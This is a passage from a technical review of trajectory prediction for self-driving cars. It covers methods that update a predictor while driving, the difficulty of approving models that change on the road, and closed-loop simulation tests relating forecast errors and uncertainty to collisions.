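Baniodeh and colleagues say the floor may reflect the real unpredictability of traffic, but they think it more likely that much of it comes from limited data, overlap between training examples and the short list of input features. The input features matter most for differences between drivers. The models receive five seconds of history, so anything about a driver that those seconds don't reveal adds to the floor. Another million hours of driving would not remove that part, but a longer history might.

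The Waymo study did not compare performance in familiar and unfamiliar cities, so it cannot show whether scale alone would make a predictor work in a new city. It suggests a cheaper way to gather local data, though. Models trained only on the movements of other road users could also predict the recording vehicle's path, and ten miles of those movements helped as much as two or three miles of the vehicle's own driving. However, Waymo's cars recorded all of these movements, and recordings from other sources may be less useful.

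On this evidence, recordings from the new place do more than a much larger quantity from elsewhere, which fits the theoretical argument.

### Changed places and changed habits

When a predictor does worse in a new city, these tests rarely show whether the roads or the drivers are responsible. Singapore's junctions, traffic rules and driving customs all differ from Boston's, and the Boston-trained model's error of 3.4 combines the effects of all three. The cause affects the remedy, because data from other places can cover unfamiliar situations but cannot show how local drivers respond differently to familiar ones.

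Researchers could separate the effect of the roads from that of the drivers by comparing what drivers did in closely matched situations in both cities, much as DriveDNA did with individual drivers. None of the transfer tests described here makes this comparison.

Splitting a single dataset by safety relevance keeps the cities the same but still mixes differences between drivers with differences between situations. Stoler and colleagues' score rises with speed, acceleration and abrupt changes in acceleration, so the held-out scenes will include more fast and erratic drivers as well as more awkward junctions. Bending the road avoids this problem because the recorded approach is still the same driver's. But nobody drove the altered road, so researchers can check only whether the forecast is possible, not whether it matches what that driver would have done.

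The datasets also record each road user too briefly to reveal much about that person. A Waymo scene lasts about nine seconds, and scenes with the same driver are not linked. The 26% rise in collisions on the safety-relevant scenes could therefore come from a few unusual drivers, whom a predictor might learn to recognise, or from ordinary drivers in situations where anyone would be hard to predict.

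## Experiments that update the predictor while it drives

Error on unfamiliar scenes can rise for reasons other than fixed parameters. Updating the parameters during driving tests more directly whether keeping them fixed causes the error. If it does, a predictor that corrects its parameters using its own recent errors should forecast better.

A smaller error after updating can still have several causes. The update may have captured one driver's habits or behavior common to drivers in the new place. It may also have corrected weaknesses in the starting model that better training would have corrected. Checking how far ahead the predictions improve, and whether changing the fixed model would reduce the error as much, helps to separate these causes.

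### One update, step by step

The 2021 method of Wang and colleagues uses a Kalman filter, a standard tool for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, to estimate the weights in one layer of a network. The measurements are the positions of the car whose motion the network forecasts.

The predictor has two stages. The first network estimates which gap in traffic the driver will enter and how far the car will travel in the next three seconds. The second takes that goal and the last second of motion and returns 30 positions, a tenth of a second apart. The filter updates only the second network, because it takes too long to find out the driver's true goal.

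The filter assumes that some set of weights suits the driver and that this set changes slowly:

$$\mathbf Y_t=f(\mathbf S_t,g_t,\theta_t)+u_t,\qquad \theta_t=\theta_{t-1}+\omega_t$$

Here $\mathbf Y_t$ is the car's true path, $f$ is the network, $\mathbf S_t$ is the recent motion, $g_t$ is the goal and $\theta_t$ is the set of weights. The term $u_t$ is the error that remains even with the right weights, and $\omega_t$ is a small random change in the weights from one step to the next. Both average zero, and the engineers choose their variances, $R_t$ and $Q_t$.

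Every tenth of a second, the program does the following:

1. It compares the forecast it made $\tau$ steps ago, $\hat{\mathbf Y}_{t-\tau,t}$, with the positions observed since then, $\mathbf Y_{t-\tau,t}$.
2. It computes how much each forecast position would move if each weight changed slightly. These sensitivities form the matrix $H_t$.
3. It computes the gain $K_t$, which converts an error in position into a correction to the weights.
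4. It corrects the weights and then revises $P_t$, its measure of how uncertain the weights still are.
5. It makes the next forecast with the corrected weights.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

$$H_t=\frac{\partial \hat{\mathbf Y}_{t-\tau,t}}{\partial\hat\theta_{t-1}},\qquad K_t=P_{t-1}H_t^{\top}\left(H_tP_{t-1}H_t^{\top}+R_t\right)^{-1}$$

$$\hat\theta_t=\hat\theta_{t-1}+K_t\left(\mathbf Y_{t-\tau,t}-\hat{\mathbf Y}_{t-\tau,t}\right),\qquad P_t=\lambda^{-1}\left(P_{t-1}-K_tH_tP_{t-1}+Q_t\right)$$

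Hats mark estimates, and the forgetting factor $\lambda$ is equal to or slightly less than 1. The gain is large when the weights are uncertain (large $P$) and small when the observations are noisy (large $R$).

For example, suppose the predictor has a single weight, the driver's acceleration in m/s², and the program waits three steps, or 0.3 seconds. One extra m/s² moves a car by ½ × 0.3² = 0.045 metres in that time, so $H$ is 0.045. The predictor expected steady speed, but the driver brakes at 2 m/s², so the car is 0.09 metres behind its forecast position. Let $P$ be 1 and let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.045 metres. The gain is then 0.045 / (0.045² + 0.045²) = 11.1, and the correction is 11.1 × −0.09 = −1 m/s², which is half of the way to the true value. If the noise were half as large, the correction would be 80% of the way.

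The forgetting factor $\lambda$ keeps the filter responsive. Without it, and with $Q$ at zero, the filter in this example corrects half of the first error, a third of the next and a quarter of the one after that. After ten seconds it corrects only about 1% of each new error, so a change in the driver's habits then has little effect on the weights. Dividing by $\lambda$ keeps $P$ from shrinking to zero, and the corrected share settles at $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.9, that share is 10%, and an observation one second old counts about a third as much as a new one.

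### Twenty per cent of three centimetres

Wang and colleagues trained their predictor on 80% of 19,084 samples from one intersection in INTERACTION, a dataset of traffic filmed from drones, and tested it on the rest. Then, without retraining, they tested it on 9,711 samples from a roundabout. The intersection test shows whether updating helps with individual drivers in a familiar place, and the roundabout test shows whether it helps when the place is also unfamiliar.

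The experiments measured the error in four ways. Two score the old forecast that the filter has just used for its correction, so they mainly check that the algorithm works. The other two score the new forecast, over its first $\tau$ steps and over its full three seconds. On the first $\tau$ steps, updating cut the error by 20% at the intersection and 28% at the roundabout. The best results came from updating the last layer of the network and using two or three steps of feedback. The forecast over the full three seconds barely improved.

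The 2022 account of the complete system, which they call HATN (Hierarchical Adaptable and Transferable Network), gives the errors in metres. "Short-term" there means the next 0.3 seconds. The table shows the average displacement error in centimetres. The last column is Trajectron++, a fixed-parameter network from 2020 that Wang and colleagues ran on the same data:

| Test | Before updating | After updating | Trajectron++, no updating |
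|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection, next 0.3 s | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Intersection, next 3 s | 30.5 | 30.1 | 51.0 |
| Roundabout, next 0.3 s | 7.3 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| Roundabout, next 3 s | 81.5 | 81.5 | 125.0 |

The 20% gain is therefore 6 millimetres, and the 28% gain is about 2 centimetres. A planner can do little with an improvement of 2 centimetres over 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 4 metres, although Wang and colleagues argue that short-term accuracy matters for safety when cars are close together. Even without updating, Trajectron++ is more accurate than the updated model over the same 0.3 seconds. It forecasts accelerations and steering and then computes the path from the vehicle's dynamics, so a car can always follow the paths it predicts.

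Even these small gains are somewhat overstated. The percentages are for whichever layer and number of steps worked best in the test itself. Part of the gain also only reversed an increase in error caused by adding the goal to the network's inputs. Before that change, the network's error over 0.3 seconds was 2.7 centimetres at the intersection and 6.2 at the roundabout. Adding the goal raised these errors to 2.9 and 7.3, and updating then lowered them. Measured from the errors before the goal was added, the gains are about 15% and 16%.

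Changing the design of the fixed model improved the three-second forecast far more than updating its weights did. At the intersection, adding speed and heading to the inputs, predicting movement instead of absolute position, and supplying the goal together cut the error from 88 to 30.5 centimetres. Updating the weights cut it by another 0.4 centimetres. At the roundabout, the design changes cut the error from 2.92 to 0.82 metres, and updating the weights did not reduce it further. These experiments therefore give only weak support to the claim that fixed parameters are the main cause of error, at least at the horizon a planner depends on.

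One reason is that the update does not change the goal network, which estimates how far the car will have travelled. That distance depends on whether the driver yields or goes, the decision that matters most over three seconds. When Wang and colleagues gave the network the true goal, its three-second error at the intersection fell by up to 75%, though the true goal is already close to the answer.

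The filter improved the next few steps but hardly affected later ones, which also suggests that it was tracking something temporary. In Zhang and Sun's motorway fits, a driver's deviation from the IDM persists for a second or two, which implies a correlation of 0.98 between deviations 0.3 seconds apart and 0.14 between those 3 seconds apart. A filter that merely carried over the latest deviation would therefore produce the same pattern of gains. Tracking a lasting driver trait should have improved the later steps too.

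### More evidence or fresher evidence

A longer $\tau$ makes the evidence much clearer but less current. In the single-weight example, a driver braking at 2 m/s² is only 1 centimetre behind the forecast after 0.1 seconds, which noise can easily hide. The gap grows to 9 centimetres after 0.3 seconds and 1 metre after one second. But a correction based on a one-second-old forecast describes how the driver was behaving then, and the driver may since have released the brake.

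At both sites the gain peaked at two or three steps and then declined. Wang and colleagues found that with more than seven steps (0.7 seconds) of feedback, updating made the forecasts worse than leaving the weights alone. That is very little time to learn about a driver, but it is long enough for someone negotiating an intersection to change from braking to accelerating.

*T4P* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) later found the opposite when it moved predictors between whole datasets: the same kind of Kalman update worked better with more delay. For three-second forecasts, the average error was 0.91 metres with feedback over half of the forecast and 0.69 metres with feedback over all of it. The results probably differ because the two experiments corrected different things. Information about a driver's braking is out of date within a second, while a mismatch between two datasets lasts as long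 as the car stays in the new place. The best delay therefore depends on whether the update is adapting to a driver or to a location.

### Two numbers for each driver

Updating a formula is easier than updating a network because there are fewer numbers to estimate in the short time each driver is in view. In *Online Parameter Estimation for Human Driver Behavior Prediction*, Bhattacharyya, Senanayake and colleagues (2020) estimated each driver's desired speed in the IDM and the spread of the driver's random deviations from the formula, a parameter the original IDM lacks. They kept the other IDM parameters fixed. Estimating the spread can distinguish a consistent driver from an erratic one even when the same desired speed fits both best.

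One experiment used a particle filter, which keeps a collection of candidate values for the predictor's parameters instead of one estimate. The candidates for each car start on a regular grid. At every time step, the program draws candidates, simulates the car's next position with each, and gives more weight to those whose predictions are near its actual position. It then draws a new collection in proportion to the weights, so poor candidates drop out. Small random changes to the best fifth keep the collection from converging too early.

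The tests used 15 scenes from a busy American highway (US 101) and 15 from the German highD recordings, with 20 cars in each. The table gives the root-mean-square position error after five seconds, in metres:

| Model | US 101 | German motorways |
|---|---|---|
| IDM with recommended values | 27.8 | 18.3 |
| IDM with one set fitted beforehand | 7.3 | 35.1 |
| IDM with two values estimated per driver | 5.9 | 8.0 |
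| Constant speed | 6.2 | 2.4 |

The row with one fitted set shows how poorly fixed parameters can transfer to other roads. Its desired speed of 17.8 m/s, or 64 km/h, suits a congested American highway and makes every simulated car on a German motorway slow down. Estimating each driver's desired speed removed more than three quarters of the resulting error, but assuming that every car keeps its current speed was still three times as accurate on the German roads. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suspect that the remaining error comes from the following distances, which they had left at default values. The IDM versions had no collisions in simulation, whereas the constant-speed assumption produced 113 on US 101.

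The paper describes estimating parameters from a recorded stretch of driving and then simulating five seconds, but it does not mention testing on a separate, later stretch. The errors may therefore partly measure how well the model fits driving that the filter has already processed. The method also assumes that a driver's parameters stay constant, which the regime-switching fits to highD contradict. The filter needed 30 seconds on an eight-core desktop processor to process five seconds of driving by 20 cars, which is six times too slow for use on the road.

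### Training a network to be updated

Wang and colleagues applied the Kalman filter to a network that had not been trained for updating. In *Expanding the Deployment Envelope of Behavior Prediction via Adaptive Meta-Learning*, Ivanovic, Harrison and Pavone (2022) argued that this is why such updates help little in a new place, citing HATN as an example. They proposed meta-learning instead, which trains a model on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one.

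The network ends in a layer that is linear in its weights:

$$y_t=\Phi(x_t)\,w_t+\varepsilon_t$$

The frozen part of the network computes the feature matrix $\Phi(x_t)$ from the history $x_t$, and $w_t$ contains the weights that change during driving. Because the output is linear in $w_t$, the Kalman equations are exact here, whereas they were an approximation for HATN's network. During training, the program runs the updates along each recorded path, scores the forecasts that follow, and adjusts the frozen part so that the updates would have worked better. The frozen part thus learns features that a small correction to the last layer can adapt to a new place.

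The size of the noise $\varepsilon_t$ also depends on the situation, and the network learns it. At a junction where a car is equally likely to turn or go straight, the noise is large and the gain is small, so the filter learns little from the driver's choice. HATN's filter uses one noise level everywhere, so it corrects the weights as strongly after an unpredictable choice as after habitual behavior.

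Ivanovic and colleagues tested 20 transfers among five filmed pedestrian scenes. The average error was 0.59 metres with updating, 0.63 for the same network without updating, and 0.96 for the best earlier method. Updating therefore reduced the error by about 6%, and most of the advantage over earlier methods came from the network and its training. Updating increased the error in at least five of the transfers.

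They also compared their update with ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts weights by following the gradient of the error. Fine-tuning's probabilities were well calibrated at first, but it overfitted the new data and its calibration got worse as more data arrived. The Kalman version stayed calibrated, which may matter more than the 6% for a planner that weighs several possible paths.

Ivanovic and colleagues cite earlier evidence that memory alone does not let a recurrent network with frozen weights transfer well enough. This qualifies the theoretical result that such a network can infer a driver's type from history, because the theory assumes that training included drivers like the new one. Ivanovic and colleagues combine a memory for recent motion with a filter that updates the last layer.

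### Learning from every car in the scene

By 2024 researchers had begun to update more than the last layer. Park and colleagues argued that a last layer alone has too little freedom to represent new kinds of interaction, so it underfits. They also argued that it overfits to the few examples it gets, because feedback is late and scarce. However, updating deeper layers from the same scarce feedback tends to destroy what the network learned in training.

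Their method, T4P, adds a second source of feedback. The program hides parts of the observed tracks and the map, and the network must reconstruct them. This task needs no forecast errors and requires the network to model how cars and lanes relate in the new place, which makes it safer to adjust the deeper layers. Each road user also gets a token, a short list of numbers that the network adds to its description of that road user. A new car starts with the average token for its class. The program updates the token while the car is in view, with a learning rate 50 times that of the shared weights. When the scene ends, the program averages the tokens by class to set the starting tokens for the next scene. These averages lose the details of individual road users but keep some information about local driving.

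The table gives the minADE over six paths, in metres, for networks trained on one dataset and tested on another. The Kalman column is an update of the last layer in the style of Wang and colleagues:

| Training data → test data | Forecast | No updating | Kalman update | T4P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION → nuScenes | 3 s | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| INTERACTION → Lyft | 3 s | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
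| nuScenes → Waymo | 3 s | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| nuScenes → Lyft | 6 s | 1.12 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Waymo → Lyft | 6 s | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 6 s | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

T4P's gains are much larger than HATN's and extend over the whole forecast. On average, it cut the error by 56% for three-second forecasts and 20% for six-second ones. The gain depends strongly on the data the network was first trained on. Networks trained on INTERACTION, a dataset filmed at a few intersections and roundabouts, improved by 49% and 72%, while those trained on Waymo's far larger dataset improved by 12% and 14%. A company that already trains on broad data should expect gains nearer the lower figures.

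In the same comparison, the meta-learned method had an average error of 0.99 metres on the three-second forecasts, slightly worse than the 0.96 metres of a network with no updating. This is weak evidence against updating, because the meta-learned method uses a different network, and updating cut that network's error from 2.14 metres to 0.99.

The test provides limited evidence about individual drivers. The score counts only the best of six predicted paths, so it does not measure whether the update improved the probabilities assigned to them. T4P also learns from a forecast only after the true path is complete, which takes three seconds for the short forecasts and six for the long ones. Many cars at a junction will have left before the first correction specific to them, so most of their benefit must come from what the network learned from other traffic.

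### From Boston to Singapore

The most recent experiments update end-to-end models. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that changes only the scale and offset parameters in a model's normalisation layers. In SparseDrive, the planner used in the paper's geographic test, these are 7,680 of 86 million parameters.

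Two signals guide the changes. The first is the model's confidence in what it detects. If a detector gives an object a score near 0.5, the update pushes the score towards 0 or 1. The second is the difference between where the model's previous plan placed the car at this moment and where the car actually is. The confidence signal can make the model more certain of a mistaken detection, and the position signal is included partly to limit this effect.

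To test a change of city, they trained SparseDrive only on the Boston part of nuScenes and ran it in three districts of Singapore. The path error is the average distance in metres between planned and recorded positions over three seconds, and the collision rate is the share of plans that would hit something in the recording:

| Place | Path error before | Path error after | Collision rate before | Collision rate after |
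|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (no updating) | 0.61 | – | 0.01% | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 | 1.25 | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 | 0.90 | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.10% | 0.06% |

Updating reduced the path error by 5% to 15% in every district, but errors in Singapore were still one and a half to two times the Boston figure. Nobody trained a SparseDrive on Singapore data for comparison, so part of that gap may come from harder traffic. In Feng and colleagues' nuPlan test, a predictor trained on Singapore data had 38% less error there than one trained on Boston data. The two tests used different models and scores, but training on local data appears to reduce error considerably more than updating while driving.

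Fang and colleagues also picked out scenes with strong interaction between vehicles, which make up under 5% of the Singapore test data. On clear images, updating cut the collision rate in these scenes from 1.15% to 0.29%. This is the result closest to forecasting other drivers, but the set is so small that a few events could account for the drop.

The experiment provides less evidence about other drivers than its title might suggest, because the update never scores a forecast of another car. It adjusts the vehicle's own plan using the vehicle's own motion. In the nuScenes recordings, a human was driving, so differences between the model's planned position and the car's recorded position gave the model information about what a local human did. A vehicle that follows its own plans does not get this information, since it will usually be about where it planned to be.

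Fang and colleagues tested the method with the model controlling the car, on ten simulated routes with heavily degraded camera images. The overall driving score rose for all five models. Collisions became less frequent for three of them and stayed the same for the other two. Ten routes is a small sample, and for models with several settings, the researchers reported the setting that scored best after updating. The result suggests that the method can help a vehicle when its camera images are poor, but the experiment did not test a change of city.

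### Noise, drift and the time an update takes

All of these methods risk learning from tracking errors as if they were changes in the driver's behaviour. In the single-weight example, suppose that the driver had kept a steady speed and the 9 centimetres came from the tracker. The filter would still have added 1 m/s² of braking, and the forecast for three seconds ahead would have moved by 4.5 metres. *Hierarchical Adaptable and Transferable Networks (HATN) for Driving Behavior Prediction* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem in its experiments because it assumes perfect perception and localisation and uses drone recordings, which are much cleaner than tracks from a moving car.

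Noise also limited the end-to-end method. When Fang and colleagues added motion blur and errors in the vehicle's measured position, updating a planner called UniAD recovered 58% to 72% of the lost path accuracy at position errors of up to a metre. At two metres it recovered only 4%, and at four metres it made accuracy slightly worse. The feedback used for updating is therefore least reliable in the bad conditions where updating is most attractive.

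Small errors in successive updates can also accumulate until the model loses abilities it had at the start. In one stretch of driving, updates without safeguards made SparseDrive lose 28% more accuracy than it had already lost to noisy images, while updates with safeguards recovered 26%. The safeguards keep the weights close to a running average of their recent values and reject any change that would have placed the car less accurately. An update can also make paths more accurate without making them safer. With the rejection step removed, UniAD's collision rate under heavy image noise rose slightly, from 0.95% to 0.96%, while its path error fell from 1.38 to 1.28 metres.

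The simplest protection against drift is to reset the model to its original weights regularly. Fang and colleagues do this at the end of every nuScenes scene. The reset also erases what the model has learned about Singapore, so it starts the next scene with its Boston-trained weights.

Updates must run quickly, which favours methods that change few weights. HATN's update took 0.03 seconds per sample with one step of feedback and 0.1 seconds with three, on a desktop computer with an ordinary graphics card. At ten observations a second, three steps use up the entire interval. Wang and colleagues point out that faster code would help. But a car in traffic has many neighbours, and keeping separate weights for each one multiplies the work. The matrix $P$ in Kalman methods also limits how many weights can be updated, because it has a row and a column for each one. For a layer of 1,000 weights it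 has a million entries. For all 1.5 million weights of the smallest network in Navarro and colleagues' comparison it would have more than two trillion, which explains why Kalman methods update only one layer. Fang and colleagues' update averages 20 milliseconds per frame across six models, but on a data-centre processor.

Individual drivers are harder to learn than places because the vehicle observes each driver for only seconds, and faster computers will not change that. In DriveDNA, even a few minutes of a driver's history lowered the forecast error by only 0.8%, and none of the updating methods has that much history.

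### Approving a model that changes

After its first update on the road, a predictor no longer has the weights that passed the release tests, and two vehicles in the same fleet may soon respond differently to the same scene. After a crash, investigators would need the weights in use at the time as well as the sensor data.

Limiting the updates can reduce the problem. Fang and colleagues clip each weight to within 0.005 of its running average, and after each frame they move the average a fifth of the way towards the new weight. The average can therefore shift by at most 0.001 per frame, so no weight can end a 40-frame scene more than about 0.045 from where it began. Without the resets, an hour of driving at two frames a second would allow a shift of about 7, which is too large to be a useful limit. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their clipping does not bound the distance from the original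 weights.

Engineers could instead seek approval for the whole procedure, meaning the starting weights, the update rule, the clipping and the resets. Together these determine what the vehicle does with any given history, so in principle they are as testable as a frozen network, but in practice the tests become much larger. A frozen network with a five-second window responds only to the last five seconds, so testers can cover it with short scenes. An updating model may behave badly at a junction because of a tracking fault ten streets earlier. To find such cases, testers would have to replay long drives, including some with faulty feedback, and then check the forecasts for the rare situations those drives did not contain.

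## Closed-loop tests: from a wrong forecast to an unsafe action

Whether a forecast error causes a crash depends on what the planner did because of the forecast and how much road was left when the error became apparent. A one-metre error can cause a crash, while a five-metre error does no harm if the vehicle never comes near the other car. Only a closed-loop test can show either factor, and researchers nearly always run these tests in simulation.

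### How a wrong belief uses up the road

Suppose the autonomous vehicle approaches the side road at 40 mph (64 km/h). The predictor expects the waiting car to stay put, so the planner holds its speed. When the vehicle is 60 metres away, the car pulls out and stops across the lane, because its driver has seen traffic coming the other way. Once the forecast changes, the vehicle needs about half a second to choose a new path and apply the brakes. It then slows at 4 m/s², which is firm but short of an emergency stop. With speed $v$, delay $t_d$ and deceleration $a$, the stopping distance is

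$$d = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

From 40 mph this gives 9 + 40 = 49 metres, and from 25 mph (40 km/h) it gives 5.6 + 15.6 = 21 metres. For each further second of wrong belief, the vehicle travels another 18 metres at 40 mph or 11 metres at 25 mph.

| Time until the forecast is right | From 40 mph | From 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | stops 11 m short | stops 39 m short |
| 0.5 s | stops 2 m short | stops 33 m short |
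| 1 s | hits the car at 27 km/h | stops 28 m short |
| 2 s | hits the car at 51 km/h | stops 16 m short |

At 40 mph the vehicle can still stop in time if its forecast is wrong for up to about 0.6 seconds, and at 25 mph for up to about 3.5 seconds. The example is severe, since most cars that pull out keep moving and clear the lane. The vehicle could also brake harder. At 6.9 m/s², near the limit for the tyre friction that Bahari and colleagues assumed, it would stop from 40 mph in 32 metres, which is short enough to avoid a collision after a one-second error but not after a two-second one.

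Updating the forecast several times a second doesn't always correct an error sooner. A predictor that assigns too low a probability to this kind of driver can stay wrong until the car's motion clearly contradicts the forecast, and a car that accelerates from a stop at 2 m/s² moves only one metre in the first second.

### Four ways for a forecast to be wrong

In the example, the predictor missed a hazard. Its forecast either left out the possibility that the car would enter the lane or gave it no weight.

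The reverse error is predicting a hazard that doesn't exist. For example, a driver creeps forward to see past a parked van, the predictor forecasts that the car will pull out, and the autonomous vehicle brakes unnecessarily.

Timing errors are harder to spot in the scores. Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts that the car will cross, and the planner times the autonomous vehicle to pass just behind it. If the car is moving at 5 m/s and its driver hesitates for one second halfway, the forecast is off by only 5 metres, but the autonomous vehicle arrives while the lane is still blocked.

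Finally, a predictor can list the right paths but give them the wrong probabilities, for example by assigning a brisk departure a 5% chance when it should be 50%. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) illustrates this with one scene in which a nearby car might turn right. A poorly calibrated predictor failed to anticipate the turn, and the resulting plan was jerky and did not account for the risk. With a better calibrated predictor, the same planner avoided the places the car was likely to reach.

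Late recognition may be common in learned driving models. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained simple classifiers on a network's internal activations to predict where nearby cars would be one to four seconds later. In simulated collisions of a model trained to imitate human drivers, the signal for the region around the vehicle was weak and diffuse four, three and two seconds before impact, and became clear only in the last second. At 40 mph, a car travels 18 metres in that second but needs 49 metres to stop. A model trained by trial and error in simulation showed much the same pattern, although it crashed too rarely to give a firm result.

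Jeon and colleagues also edited the internal forecast for one other car and checked whether the vehicle's plan, read out in the same way, changed. It changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error model and 40 of 64 for a third network, so these networks use their forecasts of others when they plan. The evidence that better forecasts would prevent crashes is weaker, because the researchers inserted a conflict that wasn't there in 147 of the 181 cases and corrected a real mistake in only 34. They also read the new plans from the network without letting the vehicle drive them.

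### Why doubt is safer than false confidence

A planner that accounts for uncertainty in its forecast can gain time by braking gently, with little loss of speed. Suppose that, in the 60-metre example, the predictor gives the car a fair chance of pulling out, and the planner slows the vehicle at 1.5 m/s² until the forecast becomes clear. If that takes one second, as in the third row of the table, and full braking begins half a second later, the vehicle stops after 56 metres, 4 metres short of the car. With the overconfident forecast, the vehicle hit the car at 27 km/h. If the other driver waits instead of pulling out, the vehicle that braked gently has lost about 5 km/h.

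Braking in response to a doubtful forecast can cause a collision if the doubt is misplaced or the braking is too hard. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 18 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s² for a false hazard, and the driver behind needs 1.5 seconds to react. Even if that driver then brakes equally hard, the car behind travels 27 metres further than the vehicle before stopping. Driver 1 in Kesting and Treiber's Stuttgart recordings had a fitted time gap of 1.12 seconds, which puts that driver about 22 metres behind at this speed. The two cars would collide unless the follower braked harder.

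Too much caution can also bring the vehicle to a halt in traffic. According to *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (2026), most of the planning methods it reviews allow no collision risk, which may leave the planner with no permitted path, so the vehicle stops. Human drivers tolerate a small risk. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) says underconfidence leads to the "freezing robot" problem. It adds that when planners cap the probability of collision, the observed collision rate is often far below the cap, so they give up more progress than necessary.

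The same paper describes how large uncertainty can lead a planner to take more risk. Suppose the vehicle will collide if another car ends up within 1 metre of a certain point, and the forecast is centred on that point. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 1 metre, the collision probability is 68%. If the standard deviation is 20 metres, the probability is 4%, and a planner that accepts risks below 5% will drive on. The computed risk falls because the forecast spreads the probability over a wider range, so a wider forecast is not necessarily safer.

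In tests with recorded pedestrians, *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) found that planners using forecasts with better calibrated uncertainty sometimes took a longer route or waited for people to pass, with a moderate increase in travel time and path length. Small improvements in calibration made no noticeable difference to the plans.

### Whether smaller forecast errors mean better driving

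*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the predictor with the lowest displacement error also gives the best driving. The study used SUMMIT, a simulator with real city maps and crowded traffic. It paired each of eight predictors, from a constant-velocity rule to neural networks, with each of two planners and ran every pair through 50 scenarios. One planner reacts to a single forecast from moment to moment, while the other searches through many possible futures and allows for uncertainty. Driving performance was the average of scores for safety (the share of time spent more than a metre from everyone else), average speed and smoothness.

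Tran and colleagues found no significant relation between a predictor's ADE on recorded data and driving performance. With the searching planner, the vehicle even tended to drive better when the predictor had larger errors, though this could have been chance. They also measured ADE during the simulated drives, where the predictions influenced the vehicle and the vehicle influenced the traffic. This ADE was related to driving performance. They call the difference between the two settings the dynamics gap, and calculate that it explains 77.0% of the mismatch between ADE on recorded data and driving performance for the reactive planner and 70.3% for the searching one.

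Those percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. They appear to measure how far the correlation moved towards a perfect −1. If so, it went from about 0 to −0.77 for the reactive planner and from +0.65 to −0.51 for the searching one. With only eight predictors, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only the −0.77 is.

The predictor's speed also mattered. When the searching planner had to run in real time, it scored 0.753 with the constant-velocity rule, which takes a millisecond, and 0.637 with the network LaneGCN, which takes 24 milliseconds. With 30 times as long to compute, it scored 0.761 with the rule and 0.742 with LaneGCN. A slow forecast leaves the planner less time to compare options, an effect that displacement error on a dataset doesn't measure.

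### A planner that keeps a second plan

Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, ran a similar test with stronger networks on nuPlan, a planning benchmark that replays or simulates traffic from about 1,300 hours of real driving. They chose 50 scenes, each 15 seconds long, in which the vehicle and another road user would reach the same point within three seconds of each other. The other road users followed their recorded paths and did not react to the vehicle.

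They paired each predictor with two planners. The first uses only the most probable path for each road user. The second, a contingency planner, prepares a separate plan for each group of possible futures but starts them all with the same movements, so the vehicle can wait to choose until it has seen more. The table gives the minFDE during the simulated drives, the share of scenes with a collision that was the vehicle's fault, and the nuPlan score, which runs from 0 to 1.

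| Predictor | minFDE | Collisions, single path | Score, single path | Collisions, contingency | Score, contingency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 0 m | 12% | 0.746 | 2% | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 1.95 m | 14% | 0.654 | 6% | 0.837 |
| MTR | 2.20 m | 12% | 0.697 | 8% | 0.818 |
| MTR with 86% fewer weights | 2.31 m | 16% | 0.697 | 2% | 0.850 |
| AutoBot | 2.47 m | 14% | 0.585 | 8% | 0.790 |
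| Simple motion rules | 4.00 to 8.22 m | 18% | 0.697 | 4% | 0.748 |

The choice of planner made more difference than the choice of network. Every predictor scored higher with the contingency planner, and the single-path planner collided in six of 50 scenes even when it was given everyone's exact future movements. The networks ranked differently on accuracy than on driving. The smaller MTR was slightly less accurate than the full one but led to better driving with the contingency planner, with one collision against four. A difference of three collisions in 50 scenes is weak evidence that the smaller network is better, but there is no sign that the larger network's extra size improves driving. The contingency planner also drove about a tenth slower on average, so some of its safety may come from caution.

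Forecast accuracy did matter at the extremes. With the contingency planner, driving stayed good up to an average forecast error of about 1.3 metres, and the simple motion rules gave the lowest score. The single-path planner was hurt most by forecasts that switched manoeuvres between cycles. AutoBot's forecasts often did this, and the vehicle drove jerkily. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between such switches and driving performance, so how much the switches matter seems to depend on the planner.

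The networks were trained on four datasets other than nuPlan. Wayformer's minADE rose only slightly, from 0.50 metres on scenes like its training data to 0.57 on nuPlan as a whole, but it reached 0.87 on the 50 interactive scenes. Broad training had largely solved the problem of forecasting in a new place, but the forecasts were still least accurate in interactive scenes, where the vehicle most needed them.

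Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, found a similarly weak relation between ADE and driving performance in 9,059 scenarios. They propose scoring a predictor on accuracy in simple scenes, such as steady motorway driving, and giving more weight to the spread of its predicted paths as a scene becomes more critical, because at a junction the planner must account for anything a nearby driver might plausibly do. However, a predictor can raise its spread score by including paths that no driver would take.

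### Scores for the vehicle's own path

A second line of research compares the vehicle's planned path, not its forecasts of others, with what a human driver did. The 2023 nuPlan contest drew attention to the difference between doing well on this comparison and driving well in closed loop. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that machine-learning entries did relatively well when the contest only compared paths, while the best entry in closed-loop driving consisted mostly of hand-written rules.

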